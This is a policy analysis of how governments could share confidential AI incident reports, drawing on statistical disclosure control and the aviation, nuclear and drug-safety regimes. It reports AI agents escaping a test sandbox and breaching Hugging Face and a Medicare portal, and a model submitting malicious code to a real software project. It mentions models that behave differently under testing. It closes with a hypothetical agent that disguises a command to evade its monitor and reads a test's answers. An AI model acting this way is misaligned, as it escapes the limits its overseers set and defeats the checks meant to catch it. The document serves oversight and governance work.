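The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains the practices' main concept, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The practices also cover near misses and set up channels for reporting both kinds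 of event to the agencies.

This definition fits the Hugging Face breach much better than California's. OpenAI's agents left the sandbox without being told to, and nobody would have to prove deception or estimate the risk of catastrophe. But companies don't have to use the definition. In November, NIST, the standards agency among the three, still listed sharing incident information as future work in its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

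Hoefer also writes that companies may hold back because a frank report shows what failed and when the engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. In November, task force officials recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). GovAI likewise suggests trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early. A separate rule that would make critical infrastructure operators report cyberattacks was still waiting for White House review that month (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). It would mostly bring in reports from the victims of attacks, who may not know that an AI developer's test was the cause.

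Outside audits could produce much more detailed evidence. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump has called it "morally binding". In December, the White House said the six would hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An auditor with access to a company's logs could learn things no regulator has asked about. But an auditor normally answers to the company that pays it, and it is unclear whether any authority will see the findings.

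The federal government has therefore been promised reports, but no AI statute lists who may receive them. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The administration could probably still warn an ally in general terms, but an international panel could not count on getting anything.

### The UK and China

The UK AI Security Institute gets access to unreleased models and safeguards by agreement with the developers. Those agreements presumably govern what it may pass on, so what it can share could differ from one company to the next. A company unhappy with how the institute used its material could also offer less next time. The institute has more freedom with what it finds in its own tests. In October 2026 it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an account of a test in which an Anthropic model submitted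 malicious code to a real software project.

Chinese rules require more reporting but cover different problems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), providers of generative AI who detect illegal content or misuse must promptly stop it, correct the fault and inform the authorities. Providers of deepfake services have a similar duty. The authorities may therefore hold many reports about forbidden content but few about agents that escape from tests. As the Institute summarises them, the rules do not address foreign recipients, but China's securities law shows that the country can tightly restrict the transfer of company records abroad.

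### Who could have told whom

| Authority | What it had on the Hugging Face breach | Whom it may tell |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | OpenAI's notice and documents, then a right to demand more | EU national authorities; foreign regulators with a confidentiality arrangement |
| California | No mandatory report, because the breach fell below the threshold | Legislature, Governor, federal government, state agencies |
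| New York and Illinois | No reports, because their laws were not yet in force | Not yet tested |
| US federal government | No report that the law clearly required | No list of recipients in an AI statute |
| UK AI Security Institute | Whatever OpenAI chose to share | Probably whoever its agreements allow |

The AI Office had the most information to share and the clearest legal route for sharing it, but only with foreign regulators that had an arrangement in place. California had nothing comparable to offer in return. In an exchange between the two, California's regulator would have learned about the breach from the AI Office, despite being the closest regulator to OpenAI's headquarters.

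The public, meanwhile, learned a good deal from a technical report that OpenAI published and an investigation that it let METR, the evaluation organisation, carry out. An assessment body could read both, and they surely contain more than the four items on California's confidential form. GovAI cautions that such voluntary investigations had a limited scope and left important questions open. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know, among other things, how secure the sandbox was, what the agents' instructions rewarded, and whether OpenAI had seen warning signs before. Access to confidential data would help most with questions like these, provided that some authority had asked them.

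In another incident, one of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company has apologised. If California had received a report on the breach, Australia would not have been on its list of recipients. The AI Office could have used Article 78's gateway only if Australia had a regulator with a confidentiality arrangement, though other rules might have let it issue a warning.

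### Singapore's pilot and the aviation model

On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for AI incident reporting. He was speaking at an online meeting on frontier AI safety that involved the European Commission and 22 countries, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what information to share. They would then test ways to collect and exchange it securely, and consider a wider system only after learning what worked.

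Wong wants the pilot to include near misses and serious failures that no law requires anyone to report. Wong pointed out that most of what is known about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but that governments and businesses using the models also encounter failures. Reports from these users would give the pilot a source that doesn't depend on developers' candour, but they would not have revealed the Hugging Face breach while it was still confined to OpenAI's own computers.

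The model is civil aviation, where investigators study both accidents and near misses. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main aviation treaty, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built may take part, as may the operator's country. The sole purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators normally publish their final report, but they protect sensitive records such as cockpit voice recordings. People often report near misses through separate confidential schemes. In the United States, NASA collects such reports from pilots and removes their names, and pilots who report honest mistakes can avoid some penalties.

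Under this model, Australia would lead the investigation of the Medicare breach, and the United States could take part as the country where OpenAI built the agent. That would be a great improvement on an email to a public inbox. But aviation investigators can usually recover the wreckage and flight recorders themselves. The equivalent records for an AI agent are logs on the developer's servers, often in another country, and Australian investigators would need help from the company or an American authority to get them. The pilot would therefore need rules about who must preserve logs and hand them over, as well as a common reporting form.

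The proposal also leaves open which body in each country would take part, but Article 78 lets the EU send confidential reports only to regulators. Even if participants designed the pilot's secrecy rules to serve as the multilateral arrangement that Article 78 requires, a country represented by a research institute might still be ineligible to receive the reports.

### Alerts, hotlines and networks

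Several other plans would move information about AI incidents between companies or countries. Few of them involve confidential files.

| Plan | Status in December 2026 | What participants would share |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Agreed among developers | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities |
| Paris Call | Signed in November 2026; no deadlines | Alerts about serious incidents |
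| Network of government AI institutes | Operating since 2024 | Mainly methods and results of joint tests |
| Singapore's pilot | Proposed in October 2026 | Incident reports in agreed categories |
| US-China notification system | Proposed by the United States in September 2026 | Notice of incidents that threaten national security |

The developers' own agreement is the most specific. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to tell one another about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It is unclear how they use the agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). If the agreement works, a competitor may learn of a dangerous flaw before any foreign government does.

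Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but that promise does not override secrecy law. French officials who wanted to include confidential details from an AI Act file in an alert to Canada would still have to comply with Article 78 of the Act.

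The government institutes that test AI models formed an international network in November 2024. Such contacts can be useful, as they were among bank supervisors, but what the network can do depends on what each institute is allowed to do at home. The American member, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Foreign partners may hesitate to send the center sensitive material if they don't know who will read it.

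The plan for the United States and China is the least developed. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, announced on 20 September that Washington had proposed a notification system, but gave no details of how it would work. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping ended their summit later that week without a formal AI agreement.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that such a system would require the two countries only to accept that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. Named contacts and agreed classes of incident could help officials establish what had happened before they assumed the worst. Lim and Kok are less sure that it would work under pressure. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese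 counterparts. A notification system also depends on governments finding out about incidents in time. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and a US-China hotline would not have helped during that month unless OpenAI had told the US government.

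## Whether pooled figures can hide a single AI developer

Secrecy laws often let an authority publish totals even when it can't share the underlying files. California's yearly summary of AI incidents, for example, must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, and CalMatters (2025) noted that readers will not learn which models it concerns. But because only a handful of companies build frontier models, a reader who knows the industry may be able to work out whose incidents a figure covers.

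### Why a total needs many contributors

Suppose a statistical office publishes the turnover of mining companies in one region. If the region has only one such company, the total is that company's turnover. If it has two, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. Offices therefore usually require at least three contributors, according to sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a European handbook on protecting confidential statistics. But even 51 companies are too few if one accounts for 99% of the turnover, because the total is then a very good estimate of that company's figure.

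The handbook recommends the *p-percent rule*, which takes such dominance into account. If T is the total and x1 and x2 are the two largest contributions, the office may publish T only if:

T − x1 − x2 ≥ (p / 100) × x1

The left-hand side is what all the smaller companies contributed together. Without this remainder, the second-largest company could calculate the largest company's figure exactly, so the rule requires the remainder to be at least p percent of that figure.

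Suppose five AI developers report 40, 25, 6, 3 and 1 incidents. The total is 75 and the remainder is 10. The office may publish the total at p = 15, which requires a remainder of at least 6, but must withhold it at p = 30, which requires at least 12.

The company with 25 incidents can subtract them from 75 and conclude that the largest company had at most 50. The true figure is 40, so this estimate is 25% too high. The other contributors' estimates are less accurate. For example, the company with six incidents can only conclude that the largest had at most 69.

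sdcTools considers it essential to keep p secret. If the second company knew that p was 15, it would also know that the remainder was at least 15% of the largest count. The two add up to 50, so the largest count could be no more than 50 / 1.15, or 43 in whole incidents. This secrecy would be awkward for an AI regulator, because companies will want to know the rules before they report.

Other knowledge can also make the estimate more accurate. If the second company could guess the remainder to within half its true value, its estimate of the largest count would be off by at most 5, or 12.5%, and the total would be unsafe even at p = 15. If the four smaller developers all published their own counts, anyone could subtract their sum of 35 from 75 and get the largest developer's exact count, 40, even though that developer had published nothing.

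A company can also give the office permission to publish a total that might reveal its figure. If the largest developer did so, the office would only have to protect the next one. The remainder of 10 is more than 30% of that developer's 25, so the office could publish the total even at p = 30. The office would lose no evidence this way, and it's plausible that a developer would agree, since OpenAI published its own report on the Hugging Face breach.

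### Comparing one total with another

Two published totals can together reveal one company's figure even if neither does so alone. Suppose the four smaller developers report 35 incidents in the first year, and the largest joins in the second, when the total is 75. If the others' counts have hardly changed, readers can infer that the newcomer reported about 40. To help readers follow the trend, the office might also publish a total for only the companies that reported in both years, as the Basel Committee does for banks. Subtracting that total for the second year from 75 would then give the newcomer's exact count.

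*Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022) measures how much publishing a group's average salary reduces an attacker's uncertainty about one person's salary. Repeating the calculation without that person revealed more about their salary. When the group changed between two calculations, people were best protected if half of it was new. A regulator could therefore admit new developers in batches, though with so few frontier developers it might wait years for a second newcomer.

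Authorities can also expose a company by accident when they publish separate totals. If the EU's incident total covered the same companies as California's plus one French developer, subtracting one from the other would give a rough count of the French company's incidents. At present, the result would be less accurate because the two define an incident differently. A common definition would make the figures more useful but would remove this protection.

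*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) warns that someone who knows the release rules could file carefully designed reports and combine them with the published totals to learn about a competitor's incident. For example, if an office published a category only when it contained at least three reports, a rival could add two invented reports to a competitor's real one. California's portal accepts reports from the public as well as from developers, so the Office should check who sent a report before counting it towards a minimum.

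### Why descriptions identify a company faster than counts

An anonymous record might give only a month, July 2026, and a category, "agent left a test and broke into another company". Anyone who had read about the break-in at Hugging Face would know the record concerned OpenAI. If it also showed that staff had ignored an earlier warning, the reader would learn something about OpenAI that was not in the news stories. *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22*, a US federal guide to protecting statistics, warns that combining a release with public information can reveal confidential facts in this way.

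If pooled figures from five developers show one incident, it could belong to any of them, but each added detail rules some of them out. If every detail halves the number of candidates, three details are enough to identify one developer among five, while identifying one person among eight billion takes 33.

Even so, AI models are already good at identifying people from text. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, built 822 artificial interviews around real people and asked models to name each person. The five best set-ups succeeded about 47–48% of the time. They then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews whose subjects models could identify. At least one model still found the right person in 85.3% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, but a regulator could not reasonably publish incident reports with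 false details.

The same thing has happened with real interviews. Anthropic released interviews in which scientists discussed their work, and *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes matching the projects they mentioned to published papers. According to Wen and Li, this identified 6 of 24 interviewees. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar attempt that identified 9 of 33, although people had to check those matches by hand and the true rate is uncertain.

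These experiments concern people who had left plenty of information online, and none tested companies. But there are far fewer frontier developers than scientists, and journalists follow the developers closely, so matching an incident to a news story should usually be easier than matching an interview to a paper. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standard reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain several reports.

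### What the usual remedies destroy

The simplest remedy is to leave out an unsafe figure, but one omission often requires another. Suppose the 75 incidents consist of 60 cases of misuse, 14 data leaks and one escape from a test. If the office hides only the number of escapes, readers can find it by subtracting 60 and 14 from 75, so the office must also hide the total or a second figure. Counts of rare events are usually hidden first, and an assessment body would particularly want to know about an escape.

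Trade statisticians in the EU give special protection only to companies that ask for it, because the stricter normal rule would blank out much of their tables. An AI regulator could do the same, although developers with something to hide would presumably ask for protection.

Broader categories keep every incident in the count but hide what kind each one was. If the office merged escapes with data leaks, it could publish 15 "security incidents". A reader could not tell whether agents were escaping from tests more often or employees were misplacing files.

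Delaying publication helps protect secrets that go out of date, such as research plans. It doesn't prevent anyone from matching a record to an old news story, and it makes the figures much less useful in a field that moves this fast. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, task length would grow eightfold in two years, about the shortest delay in the public summaries of nuclear events.

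An office can also add a random number to each total before publishing it. *Differential privacy* is a strict version of this, in which the published result must look much the same whether or not any one contributor took part. The noise must be large enough to hide the biggest contribution any contributor could make. If the office assumed that no developer would report more than 40 incidents, a common setting would produce an average error of 40 on the total of 75, making the published figure useless. Noise that hid only a single incident would produce an average error of about one, but it would leave the largest company's count almost as exposed as before.

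Findings in words can keep more of the substance than pooled figures. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to internal models and non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked what it could disclose, and then published its conclusions about all four. The companies could not veto the public report, but could redact or anonymise their own information, or drop out silently before approving its release. METR says it lost some telling details this way and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on whether an omission matters, and can't know whether a fifth company dropped out.

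The UK AI Security Institute used a similar approach for more than 30 models. It had mostly shared its results within government and with AI companies before it published a selection of combined results. Its charts show the best performance so far at each date, and it says they are not meant to compare models or developers. It reports that, for two models released six months apart, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of one as of the other. That shows how much safeguards vary, but a customer can't use it to choose the safer model. A reader could still make a good guess at which model caused a sudden jump in a chart by checking public release dates.

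### Adding up figures that nobody reveals

Companies can also calculate a total together without showing anyone their own figures. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* describes a system for pay data that works like this. Each employer adds a huge random number, or mask, to its figure. It sends the result to the university's server and the mask to an independent third party. The third party adds up the masks and gives the server only their sum, which the server subtracts. With the five invented developers, and small masks to keep the example readable, the calculation would be:

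| Developer | Incidents | Mask, sent to the third party | Masked figure, sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 812 | 852 |
| B | 25 | 377 | 402 |
| C | 6 | 590 | 596 |
| D | 3 | 141 | 144 |
| E | 1 | 266 | 267 |
| Total | 75 | 2,186 | 2,261 |

The server subtracts 2,186 from 2,261 and gets 75. It never sees that A had 40 incidents, unless it colludes with the third party.

The city of Boston's partnership with local employers has used the method since 2015. Among those employers, women earned 12 cents less for every dollar men earned in 2025, compared with 21 cents less in 2023, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026). Massachusetts has since chosen the university's platform for a state law that requires employers with 100 or more employees to submit pay data.

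Joint calculation keeps each company's input confidential, but the published total can still reveal a company's figure. Eurostat (2023), the EU's statistical office, treats these as separate problems that need separate tools. In the table, B can still subtract its own 25 incidents from the total of 75, just as it could if a regulator had added up the figures. For pay data, Baccarini and colleagues found that an attacker's uncertainty about one contributor fell by less than 5% if at least five others took part, and that limiting the fall to 1% required 24 others. Including the attacker and the target, those thresholds are seven and 26 participants. The six companies that signed the White House accord would be one short of seven, and their incident counts may well be more uneven than salaries.

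With joint calculation, the regulator also never sees A's figure, so it can't check the figure, ask about it or notice that A has left out an embarrassing case. The method is therefore better suited to figures that someone has already audited.

Eurostat has looked into how organisations in different countries could do such calculations together. Its JOCONDE project ended in March 2026 with a full design and a small prototype, according to Cybernetica, the company that carried it out, but the working system has yet to be built. Every participant would have to approve each calculation and who receives the result, much as bank supervisors can veto special reports from Basel.

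With AI models, the secret is often the model or the test itself. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (under its earlier name) and OpenMined, which develops privacy-enhancing tools. They put Anthropic's model and the institute's biology questions in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents neither side can see. The enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only the code both sides had approved. After setup, the test took less than two hours.

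Only one developer took part, so the enclave protected the model and the questions but not the company's identity. An authority could run the same test on several developers' unreleased models and publish only how many passed. But if all passed or all failed, readers would know every company's result.

### Questions that totals can still answer

Totals and anonymous findings work best for questions about the industry as a whole. An assessment body could learn whether a broad class of incident is becoming more common, if the same companies report each year and none dominates. It could track what the best models can do without naming them. It could also learn that a problem affects every developer, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

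Pooled figures that conceal each developer's identity mostly cannot answer questions about causes and rare events. Explaining how a group of agents escaped from a test requires describing the test, and a description detailed enough to help other developers would usually identify the company. Urgent warnings are also hard to anonymise, since waiting for enough similar incidents to hide the first one would delay the warning too long for it to be useful.

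A total also cannot show whether a problem is concentrated in one company. In the example, one developer had 40 of the 75 incidents, so a government might do better to start with that company. The total would also be 75 if each of five developers had 15, which would suggest that the whole industry needs new rules. The p-percent rule is meant to hide this kind of difference, so an assessment body would need the companies' permission or access to the figures themselves to find it.

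## Which design features would work for AI

An assessment body would need some access to the records behind the totals to learn which developer's agents keep escaping from tests, or why. Ten design features of the older regimes could help arrange such access, but each depended on a condition that may not hold for AI.

| Feature | Condition that made it work | Verdict | Change or limit for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
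| Collection by national authorities | Power over the company, and a use for the data at home | Carries over if changed | Collect where companies sell models as well as where they build them |
| Written gateway with permitted uses | A law that covers the recipient | Carries over if changed | Name recipients that are not regulators |
| Standard record | Shared names for the same events | Carries over if changed | A short fixed core, and a vocabulary that changes with the technology |
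| Originator consent | Suppliers with little reason to block one another | Carries over if changed | Consent in advance to standard outputs |
| Access tiers | Data that stay useful without names | Carries over | Every tier except the public one stays secret |
| Small secretariat under personal secrecy duties | Staff with few offers from the companies they study | Carries over if changed | Secondments, and a waiting period before industry jobs |
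| On-premises viewing | A host that keeps the material available | Carries over | A check that nobody has altered the logs |
| Admission checks with suspension | Members that want the data they would lose | Carries over if changed | Suspend a member's access but keep accepting its reports |
| Aggregate output | Many contributors, none of them dominant | Does not carry over | Written findings, with totals only for broad trends |
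| Secure funding from sales | Many customers, none of them essential | Does not carry over | Government contributions fixed for several years |

### Collecting and sending the reports

The Basel hub relies on each bank's home supervisor to collect its data. If AI regulators did the same, they would depend almost entirely on the United States, which has most of the leading developers and no clear federal reporting law. The EU AI Office avoids this problem because it can question American companies that sell models in Europe. Collecting reports in the countries where a model is sold, as well as in the developer's home country, would bring in more reports but also duplicates, since a company might report one failure to three authorities. The developer could put the same random event number on every report of a failure so that analysts count it once.

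An authority with legal powers may still not learn of an AI incident. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) warns about reporting channels that governments borrow from older laws on data breaches, service outages or suspicious payments. An AI incident that involves none of these may not have to be reported, however serious it is.

The gateway is simple to write. The EU's law on drug reports names the WHO, and an AI law could name a pool and an assessment body in the same way and permit each to use the reports differently. The pool's staff could analyse reports and send warnings, while the assessment body could use them only for its findings. Neither could use them to punish a company. But a legislature has to pass the clause, because regulators can't create a gateway by signing a memorandum.

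Originator consent is riskier in a small pool. Among the Basel supervisors, a veto over special reports has not stopped access from widening. But an AI pool might have only three or four members, and if one of them supplied most of the files, its veto could leave the assessment body with almost nothing. It seems better to follow the drug agencies and have members agree once to a standard set of outputs, with further consent needed only for the release of anything more detailed.

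The standard record is hard to design because people still disagree about what to record. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. It distinguishes conditions that could lead to harm, near misses, and events that did cause harm, and this distinction would make a sensible first field on a form. The vocabulary will also age quickly. A category of AI safeguard may be obsolete in two years, whereas "rash" means much the same as it did in 1968. Each record should therefore include the version of the vocabulary the reporter used, so that analysts can translate old entries.

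*Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) proposes a global database of incidents in AI-driven trading that only regulators could fill. It would have 15 mandatory fields and cover incidents in which AI-driven trades move a price by more than 5% or push volume more than 20% away from its 30-day average. To protect firms, it would give percentages instead of amounts and leave out all dates.

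Percentages are a good idea, but leaving out dates would be a bad trade-off for AI, because nobody could then tell whether a type of failure was becoming more common. Recording only the quarter would conceal the exact date while still showing trends. Gupta and colleagues tested their design on 2,999 invented incidents, so the patterns they found are weak evidence of what real reports would contain.

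### Staff, members and money

Secrecy duties are easy to copy, but the people bound by them may be hard to hire and keep. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. It adds that the OPCW already loses expertise because its staff must leave after seven years.

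The pay gap also creates a confidentiality problem. A nuclear inspector who resigns has few private employers to go to, whereas an AI analyst could go straight to a company whose rivals' files they have been reading. A waiting period before such a move would help but would also discourage applicants. A small pool needs a few people who can read an agent's logs rather than hundreds of inspectors, so borrowing staff from national regulators, which would keep paying them, might work better.

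Those logs can stay with the developer, as sensitive drawings stay in the country that owns the plant. But logs are easier to alter than a centrifuge hall, so the regulator could keep a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from its contents that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. An official could then detect tampering a year later, but couldn't use the fingerprint to recover a deleted log. The regulator would therefore also need a legal order requiring the developer to preserve the logs.

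*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a comparison of countries, offers a useful checklist for deciding which countries to admit to a pool. The checklist includes whether a country has an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, explicit coverage of near misses and a formal arrangement for sharing. It also includes whether officials have published any record since 2024 of handling a specific AI incident. That last item tests practice, which IOSCO's review of written laws doesn't. A pool should add the tax authorities' check on computer security.

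Suspension is an effective penalty for a country that receives more data than it contributes. But if the authority that supplied half the files became careless, suspending it altogether would hurt the pool more than the authority. The pool should instead cut off that authority's access to other members' records and continue accepting its reports.

Uppsala's funding is the feature least suited to AI. The centre sells a dictionary to a whole industry, but AI has so few frontier developers that any one of them might supply a large share of a pool's income. The many businesses that use AI might one day pay for a standard vocabulary of failures. Until then, governments will have to fund the pool, preferably before work starts, because the WHO promised Uppsala a share of the costs and never paid it.

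### The case for an agency like the IAEA

Many proposals go well beyond a pool of reports. In September 2026, Digital Journal reported that a candidate for UN Secretary-General had called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (*Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an international agency that would set standards for frontier AI, monitor companies' compliance and spread the technology's benefits. The agency would grow in stages out of the network of government AI institutes and might eventually inspect data centres.

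Belfield's best argument is that AI is more tangible than it looks. Training a frontier model takes enormous, visible data centres full of chips that few companies can make. Many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, while the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of states that restrict nuclear exports, have between 6 and 59 each. Brundage similarly points out in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that there are nine nuclear powers but only one TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of advanced chips, and one ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines TSMC depends on.

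In the 33 arms control treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined, multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution in 47.4% of cases, compared with 4.9% for bilateral ones. A neutral secretariat spares hundreds of states from inspecting one another, and governments find its conclusions harder to dismiss as political. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new body modelled on the OPCW that would monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Anomalies would trigger inspections automatically, so no state would have to accuse another. They chose not to address whether the major powers would sign such a treaty.

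Critics answer that AI has nothing suitable for inspectors to count. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) points out that nuclear materials leave measurable traces, so routine inspections can expose hidden work. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that AI has no input like plutonium that a few suppliers can withhold from everyone else. It accepts that chips come closest, but notes that people smuggle them, better algorithms reduce the need for them, and anyone with a copy of a trained model can copy it again.

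Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, takes the objection furthest. Inspectors can count centrifuges without any comparable capability of their own, but AI evaluators may need to be as capable as the model they are testing. A test can reveal that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one, and some models recognise tests and change their behaviour.

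Counting chips is the natural alternative to assessing capabilities, but the instruments it requires are not ready. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports one argument that verification could become manageable if it focused on hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that regulators still rely on companies' own figures for computing power. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely enough.

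Even a perfect count of training operations would give only a rough idea of what a model can do. A second paper, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), explains that a model can make up for less training by using more computation when it answers. An ability that would normally need 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24, a hundredth as many.

The critics are right about capability, and the case for counting hardware is sound within limits, but an assessment body can do without most of this. It needs to know what went wrong and how often, and a report of one failure is useful even if nobody can prove there were no others. Inspectors become essential when someone has to verify a limit, and no treaty on AI sets one yet. The IAEA's record also shows that inspection can fall short. An article by Akash Wasil in Lawfare uses the difficulties the IAEA and the OPCW met in Iran, Syria and Russia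 to show what an AI agency would have to plan for.

Some of the IAEA's methods would be useful without the agency. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 of them and discusses three in detail:

- **A database of public information:** highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission.
- **Voluntary declarations by developers:** moderately feasible, because companies already publish some of this material.
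- **Confidential lists of the hardware in each data centre:** hardly feasible for now, because no international body could require them.

The IAEA's database collects news, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day, and analysts correct the labels by hand. It is mainly useful for comparison with what states declare. An AI pool could collect similar material and look for incidents that appeared in the press but not in any regulator's report.

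### Drug safety, aviation, finance, or several bodies

Others want to borrow from regimes that learn from failures. Horowitz and Kahn would look to bodies such as the US drug agency and the UN's civil aviation organisation, which manage widely used technologies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls adverse event reporting a "critical first step" towards using data to weigh the benefits and costs of regulation. These regimes collect reports of problems, look for patterns and change the rules, which is close to what an assessment body needs. They don't have to certify that a product is harmless.

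Aviation and drug safety regulators have more witnesses to draw on than AI assessment does. An airline can't hide a crash, and drug agencies hear from doctors and patients as well as manufacturers, but often only the developer knows what happened in an internal AI test. Wei and Heim suggest separate reporting channels for different groups of people who might know about an incident. For internal tests, the developer's engineers would have their own channel, much as pilots report near misses to NASA.

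Wei and Heim also give the best reason to have several bodies. In nine safety-critical industries, they found few systems that tried both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible. The two aims call for opposite designs, since people report mistakes more readily to an office that can't fine them. Hatz also finds support for combining several institutions, partly because no single precedent fits AI.

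Dividing the work has drawbacks. A developer might have to describe one failure four times, and each body might see a different fragment of it. Small countries could not staff every committee. A shared form and event number would reduce these problems. Separate bodies would still be better than asking one office both to fine a company and to receive reports of its own failures from that company.

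### One incident, from the test to the public

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased AI agent. A monitoring program is supposed to stop the agent from opening files outside its test folder. The agent writes a command in a coded form that the monitor can't read, opens a file containing the test's answers and finishes its task. An engineer notices the next day. The developer repairs the monitor within a week, and nobody outside the company is harmed.

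The developer has the exact command, the full logs, the monitor's code, the test design and the names of the staff. It sells other models in Europe, so the EU AI Office is the obvious recipient for a report.

**Under current law, the record would probably go no further.** The incident led to none of the four kinds of harm in the EU's definition. California's test is whether the model deceived its developer and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which one coded command hardly proves. The American federal practices of October 2026 seem to cover the incident, but they are voluntary. The model is also an internal one. Ansari's *Beyond Training* cites legal research concluding that the EU's Act applies to internal use with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail how the Act's duties operate there. The AI Office could demand the information, but it would have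 to know what to ask for.

A duty to report near misses would fix this. South Korea's guidance for financial firms goes further and requires a report when there is only a concern that an incident may occur, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

If the developer volunteers a report, the AI Office learns the names of the company and the model, the date, the safeguard's purpose, the general method, how the engineer noticed the problem and whether the repair is complete. The exact command and the logs stay at the developer's office, where officials can read them.

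Before sending the record to a pool, the AI Office replaces the company's name with a code and the exact date with the quarter. Each company keeps the same code, so analysts can see whether ten failures come from one company or ten.

**Article 78 would also prevent an international secretariat from receiving the record**, because a secretariat is not a regulator. Until the law changes, the "pool" would have to be a set of files that regulators share among themselves.

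Suppose the pool collects a dozen similar cases from five developers in a year. Its staff write a finding for the assessment body that monitors at several companies missed coded commands, and that people noticed most of the cases before any automatic alarm did. A few named members of the assessment body may question the staff and read the coded records in a closed room. The pool's members all agreed to this kind of output when they joined, so the pool doesn't need to ask the AI Office again.

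**The third obstacle is that no legal gateway allows disclosure to an assessment body.** The AI Office could probably share the finding if it exposed no secrets, but not the records behind it.

| | AI Office | Pool | Assessment body | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact command and logs | At the developer's office | No | No | No |
| Company and model | Yes | Code for the company | Code, in the closed room | No |
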